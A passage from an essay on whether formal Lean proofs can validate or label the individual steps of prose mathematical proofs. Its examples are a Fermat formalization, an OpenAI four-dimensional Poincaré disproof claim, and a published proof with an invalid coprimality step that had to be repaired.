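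The more important limit for process supervision is that Jana and colleagues neither reward nor measure whether a proof is faithful, which they define as following the strategy and intermediate lemmas of the original. They leave this out because they consider no existing check reliable. Their 79.8% figure is for theorems, so it doesn't show how many steps of the original proofs survived translation.

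### Does a formal proof validate the prose?

A Lean proof of the final theorem shows that the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is faithful. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matches Mathlib's version. But a formal proof can prove the same theorem with different reasoning, which is FaithSieve's locality problem applied to a whole proof.

OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure as the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the main manuscript and the Lean proof use different mathematical tools to tell a counterexample from the standard sphere. The Lean proof also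 covers only one counterexample, while the papers describe infinitely many. The Lean proof settles the conjecture, but it can't be used to label any sentence of the main manuscript.

Even the author of a formal proof may not know which prose argument it matches. The Fermat proof needed a result by Barry Mazur, who had published related arguments in 1977 and 1978. About five hours after the agents finished that part, Claude reread the statements to work out which argument the proof used. It concluded that the proof followed the 1977 argument, as a human reviewer had said.

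A formal proof also can't replace the explanation a reader wants. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of OpenAI's manuscripts buries its key idea deep in the text, and adds that the Lean proof gives him no understanding.

Tan's project comes closer to checking a text, because he worked through a published proof by hand and without AI. He distinguishes this kind of formalization, which examines every argument, from merely obtaining code that verifies the final statement. Yet his Lean proof doesn't validate the original either, because he had to repair it. One step in the published proof requires 101 and 10y − 1 to have no common factor, and the reason given is that 101 is prime and 10y − 1 is larger. That reasoning is invalid because a prime can divide a larger number, and Tan found a permitted value of y for which 101 does divide 10y − 1. He then changed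 the construction so that y is always a multiple of 101, which means 10y − 1 always leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 101.

The theorem is true, and Lean accepts the repaired proof. But a trainer who used that result to label every sentence of the published proof would mark the invalid step as correct.
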